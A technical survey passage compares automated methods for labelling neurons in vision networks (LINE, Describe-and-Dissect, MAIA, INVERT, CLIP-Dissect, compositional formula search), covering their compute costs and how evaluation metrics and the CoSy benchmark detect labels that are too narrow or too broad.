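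The candidate that activates the neuron most therefore doesn't always win. A runner-up with a similarity of 0.9 scores 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 and beats a leader with a similarity of 0.6, which scores 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. In practice the choice of rule matters little. When Bai and colleagues tried two simpler rules, the average human rating stayed between 3.91 and 3.95 out of 5.

The generated images are meant to break accidental pairings in the probing dataset, such as sharks with blue water. They do this only to the extent that the generator can separate the two, and a prompt for a shark will usually produce water too.

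Paid raters compared the labels with each neuron's ten top images. For a ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect's labels averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect and 3.21 for MILAN, and raters chose its label as the best of four about half the time. Most of this quality comes from the captions and the summary. In a smaller study, the first candidate label averaged 3.84 without generating images, and the full procedure averaged 3.97. But raters who see only the top images can't reward a label for avoiding an accidental pairing, so these ratings may underestimate what the generated images contribute.

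The crops are harder to assess. For one neuron in an early layer, the crops yielded only the label "blue", while the whole photographs yielded "aquatic". "Blue" is probably more accurate, because early convolutional neurons respond only to small patches, though Bai and colleagues count this example in favour of whole photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues, whose method LINE uses no crops, object that crops are often unrecognisable and lead to vague labels such as "various perched creatures".

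Describe-and-Dissect also labels neurons that seem to do nothing. In a network that classifies satellite images of land, it labelled 42% of the neurons in one late layer "fishing". Removing all of them did not change the accuracy on any of the ten classes, and Bai and colleagues conclude that these neurons are irrelevant to the task. A likely reason is that they never activate, which would make their "top" images arbitrary. The label may come from ImageNet, which was part of the probing dataset and whose first class is the tench, a fish often photographed in an angler's hands. Checking that a neuron activates at all before labelling it would help avoid such labels.

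### LINE

Describe-and-Dissect generates its candidate labels only once, so if all five are poor, it can only pick the least bad. LINE (LLM-based Iterative Neuron Explanations) uses the result of each test to propose the next label. LINE needs the neuron's activations but not the network's weights.

1. Run 50 ImageNet photographs of each of the 1,000 classes through the network. Put the five classes with the highest scores on a scoreboard, along with five random classes for variety.
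2. Generate five images of each of these ten concepts and score the concept by the neuron's mean activation on them. The starting concepts then compete on equal terms with later ones.
3. Give the scoreboard to a language model, together with a list of its earlier proposals, which it may not repeat. The model reasons briefly and proposes one new concept of one to three words.
4. Generate five images of the new concept, with varied camera angles and lighting, and add its mean activation to the scoreboard.
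5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Ask the language model to summarise the three best concepts in a single one, and test it the same way. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

The language model is Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run locally, and the image generator is Stable Diffusion XL. The language model's instructions include worked examples of good proposals. In one, the highest-scoring objects are a soccer ball, a ladybug, dice and a dalmatian, and the right answer is "polka dots". The aim is to find a property these objects share, which may not be the name of any scored object.

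Zaigrajew and colleagues trace the whole process for neuron 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. Its best starting concepts were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62) and "parallel bars" (0.35). The random concepts included "beer glass" (0.19) and "chocolate sauce" (0.06). The rounds then went as follows.

| Round | Proposed concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
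| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

In the second round, the language model suggested that the pool table and the gym equipment had flat surfaces in common, but the low score ruled this out. In the third, it linked the best concepts to exercise and weights, and "weightlifting" scored twice as high as "dumbbell". This may be because the network was trained on scenes, and a person lifting weights in a gym may resemble its training images more than a dumbbell alone does.

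The remaining rounds produced no better label. Three of the ten proposals were already on the scoreboard, and repeating them added no information because the generator always produces the same images for the same concept.

### What the extra rounds contribute

On average, the language model supplied the final label for 25% of the neurons. The other 75% kept an ImageNet class name, so the starting list still matters a lot. But the loop can make up for most of what a short list lacks. When Zaigrajew and colleagues cut the list to a random tenth of its size, the language model supplied up to 58% of the labels, and the AUC on generated images fell by at most 0.06.

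They also doubled the number of rounds to 20 for 100 neurons in each of two networks. The best score rose quickly until round 5 or 6, then steadily until about round 15, and hardly at all after that. Stopping after 10 rounds therefore misses some improvement. The summary step supplied about 4% of the final labels.

A label with a higher score doesn't necessarily better describe how the neuron responds to real photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested a version that stops at the starting scoreboard, without asking the language model for proposals. On generated images, the full method raised the mean AUC from 0.90 to 0.95. On real photographs, they measured the correlation between the neuron's activations and an image-text model's scores for the label. The average correlation was 0.047 with the proposals and 0.045 without them, and the version without them did better for three of the six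 combinations of network and training data. They attribute this to LINE's score, which rewards a strong response to generated images.

INVERT labelled one neuron in the transformer DINOv3 "antelope" and CLIP-Dissect labelled it "elk", but LINE labelled it "longhorned vehicle". Generated images of a longhorned vehicle produced a mean activation of 0.85, while the top 1% of real photographs all exceeded 1.03. LINE's loop had probably merged two things that the neuron responds to, horned animals and some kind of vehicle, into one invented concept.

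### Removing the named object

If a label is right, removing the named object from a photograph should lower the neuron's activation. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this on neurons in a scene-trained ResNet-50 whose activations were strongly associated with their labels. For each neuron, they took photographs that activated it strongly and instructed an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove the object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Removing the volcano reduced the "volcano" neuron's activation almost to zero, and removing the steam train did the same for the "steam train" neuron. Removing or altering a barometer also lowered the "barometer" neuron's activation.

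The editing model sometimes left part of the object in place or changed something unrelated. For one neuron, the activation rose in one photograph out of six. Some edited images also had a different resolution, which can lower activations by itself. A drop in activation is therefore convincing only if someone has looked at the edited photograph, which makes the test hard to run on thousands of neurons.

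Even a clean edit can leave several labels possible. Removing the volcano from a photograph also removes a mountain and smoke, and the neuron might respond to either. A useful control would be to remove a different object of similar size from the same photograph. If the activation falls just as far, the editing may be causing the drop.

### When the search goes wrong

LINE tends to concentrate on whichever meaning scores best. For neuron 1255, it spent rounds 4 to 10 on weights and bars and never returned to pool tables, which had scored highest at the start. The summary combined the two as "table-based exercise", which scored lower than "pool table" alone. Zaigrajew and colleagues think the phrase captures the neuron's broader theme, but the scores are at least as consistent with a polysemantic neuron that responds separately to gyms and to pool tables.

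A simple remedy is to report several concepts from the scoreboard. Joining the top three into one label raised the average correlation on real photographs from 0.047 to 0.072, a much larger gain than the loop produced. Zaigrajew and colleagues don't use this as their standard method because the three can be near-synonyms, but they recommend publishing the whole scoreboard.

The image generator is another weak point, because a low score can mean either that the neuron doesn't respond to the concept or that the images don't show it. For abstract proposals such as "weighted axis", the requested lighting and camera angle often influenced the images more than the concept did. Ambiguous words may also produce the wrong images. The language model proposed "iron" as the metal that weights are made of, but a request for a photo of an iron could easily produce the household appliance. LINE keeps all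 its images, so users can check for these mistakes.

This problem is much more serious in specialised fields. Medical and satellite imaging may lack generators that can draw the relevant concepts accurately, and the language model must also be able to propose those concepts. If the generator can't draw a particular kind of calcification, LINE will give the right label a low score and choose another. Starting from ImageNet classes makes this worse, since the early scores influence the later proposals. A list of terms from the field would be a better start, but it wouldn't make the generated images more accurate.

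### Agents that choose their own tests

LINE and Describe-and-Dissect run the same tests on every neuron, whereas an agent can choose different tests for each one. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, in which a vision-language model, originally GPT-4V, writes short programs that combine a set of tools. It can look up the neuron's 15 top images, generate new ones, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response. For example, it might test whether a neuron for bow ties responds to one on a pet as well as on a child, or add antelope horns to a picture of a horse. It can also have a second copy of the model describe the results without being given the current hypothesis, which reduces the risk that the hypothesis biases the description.

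Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons, which they built from a segmentation system so that the correct descriptions were known. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges found MAIA's descriptions more accurate than MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and more accurate than those of human experts with the same tools in 53%, roughly a tie. Removing either the top-activating real images or the image generator made MAIA's descriptions worse. MAIA still needed supervision, because it sometimes drew conclusions from very few images or favoured evidence for its first guess, and its editing tool sometimes removed the wrong object.

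In 2024, freely available models performed far worse than GPT-4V in this role. Researchers have since built versions that don't depend on a proprietary model. Zaigrajew and colleagues cite OpenMAIA (2025), which uses open-source models. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a MAIA agent on local vision-language models, with instructions to conclude after 25 rounds. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes another successor, which lets the agent reuse results from earlier experiments.

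Letting an agent form hypotheses and run experiments doesn't guarantee better labels. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne built such an agent for features of language models, hoping to correct the errors of Delphi, an existing tool for explaining features. The agent's explanations scored no higher than Delphi's. The result doesn't show whether the agent was too weak or the scores could not detect an improvement.

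## What each method costs and which to choose

Labelling neurons takes human annotation, computing time and, for many methods, helper models that someone else trained. Methods that need less of one usually need more of another. For example, INVERT needs people to label images but doesn't need a helper model, while CLIP-Dissect needs a helper model but no labels.

### Annotation

The yes-or-no answers that INVERT needs take far less work than outlines, but someone in principle still has to give 50,000 of them to add "metal token" to a probing dataset of 50,000 images.

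The user can often avoid labelling images one by one. If the concept can't occur in a collection, the user can answer "no" for the whole collection. The user can also have a program add the concept to images, so that nobody has to label them by hand. Bykov and colleagues pasted random text onto ImageNet photographs, so they knew which ones contained it without looking.

MILAN may need new human descriptions of neurons for each new field. CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect and LINE need no annotation from the user, although LINE takes its starting concepts from ImageNet's labelled photographs. Open-vocabulary masks need only a list of names. But people wrote the captions and drew the outlines used to train the helper models, which may be unreliable on anything this data didn't cover.

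### Why masks are slow

On masks of 112 by 112 pixels, one logical operation handles 12,544 values per image, compared with one for a whole-image label.

INVERT scores 38,298 formulas per neuron when it searches up to length three with the 1,473 ImageNet concepts and a beam size of 3. It starts with every concept and its negation, which makes 2,946 formulas. It then keeps the best three and joins each to all 2,946, once with AND and once with OR, which gives 17,676 formulas of length two. Repeating this step gives another 17,676 of length three. If each formula takes one logical operation on each of 50,000 images, the search takes about 1.9 billion operations per neuron.

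| Form of the concept labels | Values per image | Values per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image label | 1 | 1.9 billion |
| 7-by-7 map | 49 | 94 billion |
| 112-by-112 mask | 12,544 | 24 trillion |

Using AUC keeps this saving, because a program can rank the images by activation once per neuron, then calculate the AUC of any concept by adding up the ranks of the images that have it. This avoids comparing the images pair by pair, as the definition of AUC does. A single ImageNet class has about 2.5 million pairs.

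CLIP-Dissect needs even less computation per neuron. It looks up the scores of 20,000 words on the neuron's top 100 images, which is 2 million numbers that CLIP has already computed.

### Measured times

Oikarinen and Weng timed four methods labelling all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 on a Tesla P100 graphics processor (GPU). The averages in the last column are each method's total time divided by the 3,904 neurons in these layers.

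| Method | Total time | Average per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 min 50 s | 0.06 s |
| MILAN | 55 min 30 s | 0.85 s |
| Network Dissection | over 4 hours | over 3.7 s |
| Compositional Explanations (masks with AND, OR and NOT) | well over 14 hours | well over 13 s |

CLIP-Dissect's average of 0.06 seconds per neuron applies only to large jobs. Labelling a single neuron would take much longer, because all the probing images still have to go through CLIP and the network.

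INVERT was faster than Compositional Explanations when Bykov and colleagues timed both on 2,048 neurons in one layer of an object-detection network, using a Tesla V100S. They ran Compositional Explanations on 7-by-7 maps, so it handled 49 values per image instead of 12,544. Full-size masks would probably have widened the gap.

The two comparisons can't be merged into one ranking, even though both include Compositional Explanations, because the networks and GPUs differed and the 14 hours is only a lower limit. The measurements therefore don't show whether INVERT or CLIP-Dissect is faster. Both methods avoid comparing masks, so for most users the choice between them should depend on whether they have labelled images.

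### Generated pictures and redrawn masks

LINE is much slower. Zaigrajew and colleagues report averages of 381 to 534 seconds per neuron, depending on the network, on A100 and H100 GPUs, which are much faster than a P100. At that rate, labelling 2,048 neurons would take one GPU nine to thirteen days. Generating pictures took 88% of the time, the language model's proposals took 8%, and running the pictures through the network under study took less than 1%.

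Stopping after five rounds instead of ten saves time, but it avoids generating at most 25 of 105 pictures. The starting scoreboard requires 50 pictures, the ten rounds require up to 50 more and the summary requires 5. Reusing the starting pictures could save more when there are many neurons, because the starting concepts come from only 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also suggest using a smaller generator. A larger one doesn't seem worth the extra memory and time. FLUX.1 [dev] needed more of both than Stable Diffusion XL. The concepts found with it had slightly higher activations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

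The segmentation model has to redraw open-vocabulary masks whenever the user changes a list of concepts, because adding "shop window" can take pixels away from "door". La Rosa and Gilpin redraw only the masks for the list that changed, which is a good reason to keep colours, objects and parts in separate lists.

A promptable model such as SAM 3 handles each concept separately, so a new concept would require only its own masks. Adding a word to CLIP-Dissect takes even less computation, because CLIP encodes the word once and the program multiplies the result by the image vectors it already has.

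### Finding the best formula

Trying every formula would avoid beam search's mistakes but is impractical. Broden's roughly 1,200 concepts, joined by AND, OR and AND NOT, make about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. At 0.005 seconds per formula, which La Rosa and Gilpin call optimistic, testing them all for one neuron would take about two and a half years.

Their optimal search, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, rules out nearly all of these formulas without scoring them exactly. It relies on another way of writing the IoU:

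IoU = overlap / (active pixels + extra pixels)

The extra pixels are those that fit the formula but where the neuron is inactive. The number of active pixels is the same for every formula, so the program needs only the overlap and the number of extra pixels.

1. Separate the pixels that have one concept from those that have several. For pixels with one concept, the program can calculate the effect of a connective exactly, without combining masks. OR keeps the pixels of both concepts, AND removes them all, and AND NOT keeps those of the first concept.
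2. For pixels with several concepts, calculate the smallest and largest possible result. Suppose 8 of a neuron's active pixels have several concepts, and "water" covers 6 of them and "blue" covers 5. Then "water AND blue" covers at least 6 + 5 − 8 = 3 of them and at most 5.
3. Use these limits to work out the highest and lowest IoU that a partial formula could reach with more concepts added.
4. Extend the most promising formulas first. Discard any formula whose highest possible IoU is below the lowest IoU already guaranteed for another.
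5. Calculate the exact IoU of the complete formulas that remain, and continue until no other formula could score higher than the best one found.

La Rosa and Gilpin also used the estimates from the first two steps to speed up beam search. They compared both methods with plain beam search and with beam search guided by MMESH, the earlier estimate based on rectangles. They tested 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, with formulas of up to three concepts, on an RTX 3090 GPU. The table gives the average seconds per neuron.

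| Probing dataset | Optimal search | Beam, new estimate | Beam, MMESH | Plain beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (25 concepts, no overlap) | 0.08 | 0.17 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| ADE20K (847 concepts, no overlap) | 91 | 12 | 38 | 450 |
| Broden (about 1,200 concepts, overlapping) | 5,768 | 123 | 102 | 5,929 |

On Broden, the optimal search made estimates for about 128 million formulas per neuron but calculated an exact IoU for only 47 on average. Plain beam search calculated 53,775 exact IoUs and took slightly longer. But for AlexNet and DenseNet-161, the optimal search took 4% and 17% longer than plain beam search.

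Overlap between masks slows the optimal search much more than a longer list of concepts does. Broden allows about three times as many formulas as ADE20K, but the search took over 60 times as long. Masks that CAT-Seg draws from a single list don't overlap, so the search time should be closer to ADE20K's.

All three beam searches return the same formula, so there is no reason to use the plain version with a long list of concepts. The two guided versions take similar times on Broden, but the new estimate is much faster for long formulas. On ADE20K, raising the limit from 3 concepts to 20 increased its time from 0.19 to 0.42 minutes per neuron, and that of MMESH from 0.62 to 26.6 minutes.

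Whether the optimal search is worth the extra time depends on the errors beam search makes. On Broden, beam search's error rate ranges from 9% to 39% depending on the network, but these rates include ties, where the two searches find formulas with the same concepts and the same IoU but join the concepts differently. Excluding ties, beam search missed the highest IoU for about 7% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 28% in DenseNet-161.

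Even when beam search ties with the optimal search, its label can mislead readers. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no images of ball pits in dining rooms to support this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which avoids that implication.

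At its speed on Broden, the optimal search would take about 34 days to label all 512 neurons in the ResNet-18 layer, compared with under 15 hours for beam search with MMESH. The optimal search is also slowest on neurons that match no concept well, where finding the best formula hardly matters. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first, then the optimal search on the neurons that seem interpretable.

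### Relying on other people's models

INVERT needs no helper model, and neither does Network Dissection with human masks. CLIP-Dissect needs one, LINE two and Describe-and-Dissect three. Helpers can introduce errors into the labels, and some have practical drawbacks. FLUX.1 [dev], for example, has a non-commercial licence, which may rule it out for a company.

Describe-and-Dissect used GPT-3.5 Turbo and MAIA originally used GPT-4V, both of which run on OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI changes or withdraws either model, nobody can reproduce its labels exactly. A hospital may also be unable to send its scans to an outside service. LINE's models run locally, but they need a GPU with at least 16 GB of memory. Two runs can still give slightly different results, because the language model's output is partly random.

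In return, users benefit when someone releases a better helper model. Oikarinen and Weng expected smaller benefits from better segmentation models, because each would probably work well for only a few tasks. Open-vocabulary segmentation models have since weakened that objection, though specialised images remain difficult.

### Choosing a method

A user can combine methods. CLIP-Dissect can label a whole layer in minutes, and the user can then run LINE on the 20 neurons that contribute most to a class of interest, which would take about three hours. The table gives suggested starting points.

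| Situation | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The images have whole-image labels | INVERT | It uses the existing labels and needs no helper, so anyone who doubts a neuron's label can look at the images behind it. |
| The images have no labels | CLIP-Dissect, then LINE for the most important neurons | CLIP-Dissect needs only a list of words. LINE can suggest names that aren't on the list, but it takes several minutes per neuron. |
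| The field is specialised, such as medical imaging | INVERT with specialists' yes-or-no labels for a short list of concepts | General helpers may not recognise or draw the field's concepts, and yes-or-no answers take specialists less time than outlines. An image-text model trained for the field can provide a first overview. |
| The location of the activation matters | Beam search with the new estimate or MMESH, using human masks if they exist and open-vocabulary masks otherwise | Whole-image methods ignore location. Guided beam search finds the same formulas as plain beam search, usually in much less time. |
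| There are thousands of neurons | CLIP-Dissect, or INVERT with single-concept labels if the images have labels | Neither compares masks, and CLIP's scores for the images serve every neuron. |
| The exact formula matters for a few neurons | Optimal search, after beam search has found the interpretable neurons | It guarantees the highest IoU for the chosen masks and formula length, but can take over an hour and a half per neuron. |

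## Checking whether a label is right

Most labelling methods return a name for every neuron, including neurons that match none of the candidate concepts. A label is useful only if it predicts which images activate the neuron, so checking it means testing that prediction, preferably on images that weren't used to choose the label. Researchers use four kinds of check, and a wrong label can pass any of them.

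### Four kinds of check

The quickest check is to label output neurons, whose meaning is known from training. This tests the labelling method rather than any particular label, and a method that works on output neurons may not work on hidden ones. For example, CLIP-Dissect's labels were nearly all correct for the output neurons of a ResNet-50 but got mixed ratings for hidden neurons. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also warn in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones.

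The next check tests the label on held-out images, which the method didn't use to choose it. A label that fits one set of images by chance is unlikely to fit another. But the check can miss a wrong label if two concepts, such as cows and grass, appear together in both sets. A person or a model also has to decide which of the new images show the concept.

An untrained network is a useful control for checking labels. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained on video from a camera on one child's head and on transcripts of the parents' speech. They labelled its neurons with CLIP-Dissect and found slightly under half of 200 kinds of object among the labels. When they replaced the weights of the convolutional layers with random numbers, about 28% still appeared. The number of neurons with plausible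 labels is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned those concepts.

Ke and colleagues then tested individual labels. A neuron labelled "rug" should be more active on a picture of a rug than on pictures of three other objects. This is a better test than counting names, but some of the probing images came from the same collection as the test images, so the test images were not fully held out.

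Describe-and-Dissect and LINE use generated images to choose labels, and researchers can also use such images to test a label when they have no photographs of the concept. This test can fail if the generator draws the wrong thing. It also can't show what else activates the neuron, because every image is generated from the label.

The last check removes the named object from a photograph and measures whether the activation falls, as Zaigrajew and colleagues did with volcanoes and steam trains. It can show that a neuron's response depends on something in the edited region, but it gives little evidence of how broad the label should be, because removing a poodle will lower the activation of a poodle neuron, a dog neuron and an animal neuron.

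### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Most wrong labels are too narrow or too broad. A label is too narrow if it covers only some of what activates the neuron, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. It is too broad if it also covers things that don't activate the neuron, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs. Similarly, "cat" is too narrow for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and "bird" is too broad for one that responds only to birds in flight.

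A check's scoring method determines whether it detects these errors. Suppose a neuron is equally active on the 100 dog images in a set of 10,000 and inactive on the rest. The table compares the right label with one that covers only 50 of the dog images and one that covers all 100 plus 100 cat images. IoU here compares sets of images instead of sets of pixels.

| Label covers | Active images that fit the label | Fitting images that are active | INVERT's AUC | IoU | Correlation |
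|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 dogs | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 of the dogs | 50% | 100% | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| The 100 dogs and 100 cats | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

The second column is what raters measure when they look at a neuron's top images and decide whether the label fits. They would give the label that includes cats full marks, because every active image fits it. The third column has the opposite weakness and gives full marks to the label that misses half the dogs. (Papers call these two measures "recall" and "precision", but they disagree about which is which.)

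The missing dog labels barely change INVERT's AUC. Each of the 50 labelled dogs ranks above the 9,900 images without a dog and ties with the 50 unlabelled dogs. INVERT's formula counts ties as zero, so the AUC is 9,900/9,950, or 0.995. Counting each tie as half a win, as Oikarinen and colleagues do, would raise it to 0.9975. The effect is small because the unlabelled dogs are only 50 of the 9,950 images in the comparison group. IoU falls by half because it leaves out the thousands of images that neither activate the neuron nor fit the label.

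### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues use these two errors to test the scores themselves. They start with a neuron and its correct label, recorded as a yes or no for every image, and then change the label in two ways, each of which should lower a good score. The missing-labels test randomly changes about half of the yeses to no, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test randomly changes enough noes to yes to double the number of yeses, which makes the label too broad.

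They applied the tests to 18 metrics on neurons from vision and language models, in eight combinations of model, layer and dataset. They rescaled each metric's scores to run from 0 to 1, then counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. They also simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell for over 90% of neurons in every test.

Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU passed. Correlation measures how closely the activations rise and fall with the presence of the concept. Cosine similarity does the same without subtracting the averages first. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, ranks the images by how well they fit the label and is higher when the active images are nearer the top. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

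The table gives results on real neurons for these five and for four scores other researchers have used. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each metric picked out correct labels for neurons with known meanings. A perfect result is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.

| Metric | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Picking out correct labels |
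|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| INVERT's AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Share of active images that fit | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| WPMI (related to CLIP-Dissect's score) | 95.9% | 58.8% | 0.80 |

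In the paper, "Inverse AUC" means INVERT's score, and "AUC" means a different measure, which uses the label to predict whether the neuron is active. This second measure has the opposite bias and failed the extra-labels test.

The failures come mostly from rare concepts. In the bird dataset CUB, where every concept used appears in at least 5% of the images, INVERT's AUC fell for all neurons when labels were missing. For output neurons on ImageNet, where a class covers 0.1% of the images, the AUC fell by more than 0.001 for only 21% of neurons. For a perfect neuron, the AUC would still be slightly higher with the full label than with half of it. But real neurons respond more to some dogs than to others, so the AUC can even rise if the remaining half contains the stronger responses.

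Real labels may not go wrong by losing images at random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the missing-labels test with real subclasses from WordNet, on 400 neurons they had built to represent broader categories. INVERT's AUC fell for 54% of these neurons, compared with 52% for random removal.

These broader neurons also show that ordinary output neurons are too easy a test to distinguish most metrics. On 1,000 ordinary neurons, 14 of 17 metrics picked out the correct labels almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99. When the 400 broader neurons were included, the score for the share of active images that fit the label fell from 0.999 to 0.083, while the score for correlation fell only from 1.00 to 0.94.

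A metric can pass both tests and still be unreliable in other ways. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a bird model, cosine similarity's result for picking out correct labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics' results did not change. Adding a constant doesn't change what a neuron detects, so correlation is a safer choice than cosine similarity. IoU and F1 also avoid this problem, but they require choosing a threshold above which a neuron counts as active.

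### How far INVERT's lower bound helps

The tests confirm that INVERT's bias toward narrow labels comes from its score. Its lower bound α, the smallest share of images that a label may cover, limits this bias. In the dog example, setting α to 0.01 would exclude the label that covers only 50 dogs, leaving "dog" as the highest-scoring label.

But this works only because 0.01 is exactly the right value for that neuron. If a neuron is equally active on a share s of the images, and a label covers a smaller share b of the images, all of them active, then

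AUC = (1 − s) / (1 − b)

With α = 0.01 and a neuron that responds to 2% of the images, a label that covers only half of those images, or 1% of the total, is still allowed, and its AUC is 0.98/0.99 = 0.99. If the neuron responds to 20% of the images, a label that covers 1% has an AUC of only 0.81, which is low enough to reveal that the label is too narrow. The bound therefore misses labels that are too narrow when the neuron's concept is somewhat more common than α but still rare. Raising α would exclude these labels, but neurons that really do detect a single breed would then have to be given broader ones.

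The formula also assumes equal activations. If the neuron responds more strongly to spaniels than to other dogs, "spaniel" can have a higher AUC than "dog" even when both satisfy the bound. So α limits how narrow a label can be but doesn't remove the bias towards narrow labels.

A better remedy is to use INVERT to make a shortlist, then compare the candidates by correlation or IoU. This needs no extra annotation, since every image is already labelled. Another option is to take the harmonic mean of INVERT's AUC and the paper's other AUC, which has the opposite bias. On ImageNet, this mean fell for 96% of output neurons and 89% of hidden neurons when labels were missing, and for nearly all neurons of both kinds when labels were added.

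### Checking with fewer annotations

The metrics that passed require a yes-or-no answer for every image. Asking raters about only a neuron's top images is much cheaper, which is why so many studies do only that. One compromise is to mix top images with random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation from 25 of each, it fell for only 60% of neurons in the extra-labels test. The sample contains far too many top images, so the result resembles what raters get from top images alone. Weighting each image to correct for the uneven sampling would fix this.

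Another suggestion is to combine two checks that take little effort. To detect labels that are too narrow, raters can estimate what fraction of the images that activate the neuron fit the label. Generated pictures of the labelled concept can then be used to estimate what fraction of the images that fit the label activate the neuron, which detects labels that are too broad. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two fractions.

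### The CoSy benchmark

CoSy, which Kopf and colleagues published in 2024, uses generated pictures to compare labelling methods. For each neuron and label, it works as follows.

1. A text-to-image model generates a set of pictures of the label.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, such as the ImageNet validation set.
3. Two scores compare the neuron's activations on the two sets. The AUC is the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control photograph. The mean activation difference (MAD) is

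MAD = (mean on generated pictures − mean on control photographs) / standard deviation on control photographs

If the control photographs average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the generated pictures average 0.5, the MAD is 3.

Zaigrajew and colleagues used CoSy in 2026 to compare their own method, LINE, with three others on 100 neurons from each of six combinations of model and training data. CoSy had added the class names of ImageNet and Places365 to the concept lists of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed these names, so each method used its original list. INVERT could choose only ImageNet concepts, even for networks trained on scenes, and each of its labels contained one concept. INVERT might have done better with a list suited to each network.

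| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation | Correlation, convolutional networks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 | 0.058 |

LINE leads the CoSy scores by a large margin, and its lead was statistically significant against every other method in every combination, except for the MAD against CLIP-Dissect on one scene network. In a separate comparison that included earlier layers, LINE was the only method whose average AUC stayed above 0.8 throughout.

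Describe-and-Dissect ranks last on AUC partly because of a bug. Its code cuts out the wrong regions of images when the network is a transformer, and two of the six combinations used transformers. On the four convolutional networks alone, its average AUC rises to 0.83, about level with INVERT's 0.84 but well below LINE's 0.95.

### Do generated pictures favour some labels?

Oikarinen and colleagues object that testing with generated pictures favours narrow labels. CoSy counts only the generated pictures as examples of the concept, although some control photographs probably show it too. To avoid penalising a label for these photographs, the benchmark uses AUC and MAD, which change little when some examples of the concept aren't marked as such. As a result, it can't penalise a label for being too narrow. For a neuron that responds equally to all dogs, pictures of poodles would score as well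 as pictures of dogs in general.

The benchmark may also favour LINE in particular, because both use Stable Diffusion XL to generate their pictures. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this by having LINE choose its labels with a different generator, FLUX.1 [dev]. LINE's average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still far above the other methods, so the shared generator explains only a little of the lead. This test doesn't address the first objection, because LINE still favours labels whose pictures activate the neuron strongly.

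Their other reply is the correlation test on real photographs, in which SigLIP scores how well a label fits each image. The test uses every image in the ImageNet or Places365 validation set, so a label that misses much of what activates the neuron should do worse. LINE has the highest average, 0.047, and they take this as evidence that its success is not an artefact of generated pictures.

LINE's correlation is 0.047, which is close to zero. The paper's table multiplies these correlations by ten, so it shows 0.47, which would be a fairly strong relationship. Squaring the actual correlation shows that the label accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. By comparison, the label that missed half the dogs in the dog example had a correlation of 0.71.

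SigLIP's scores add errors, so these low values don't prove that the labels are nearly worthless. In Oikarinen and colleagues' experiment with ordinary and broader output neurons, correlation picked out correct labels with a score of 0.94 when it used human labels and 0.70 when it used SigLIP. Running Zaigrajew and colleagues' test on output neurons would show how high a correct label can score. Without that reference point, the correlations can help rank the methods, but they don't support the idea that any method's labels describe the neurons' behaviour across all images.

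The overall average correlation also overstates how well LINE compares with Describe-and-Dissect. On the four convolutional networks, which the bug does not affect, Describe-and-Dissect averages 0.058 and LINE 0.056. LINE does better on the two trained on ImageNet, and Describe-and-Dissect does better on the two trained on scenes. Zaigrajew and colleagues doubt that fixing the bug would close the gap between the methods. That is reasonable for AUC, but the two methods already have nearly the same average correlation on these four networks.

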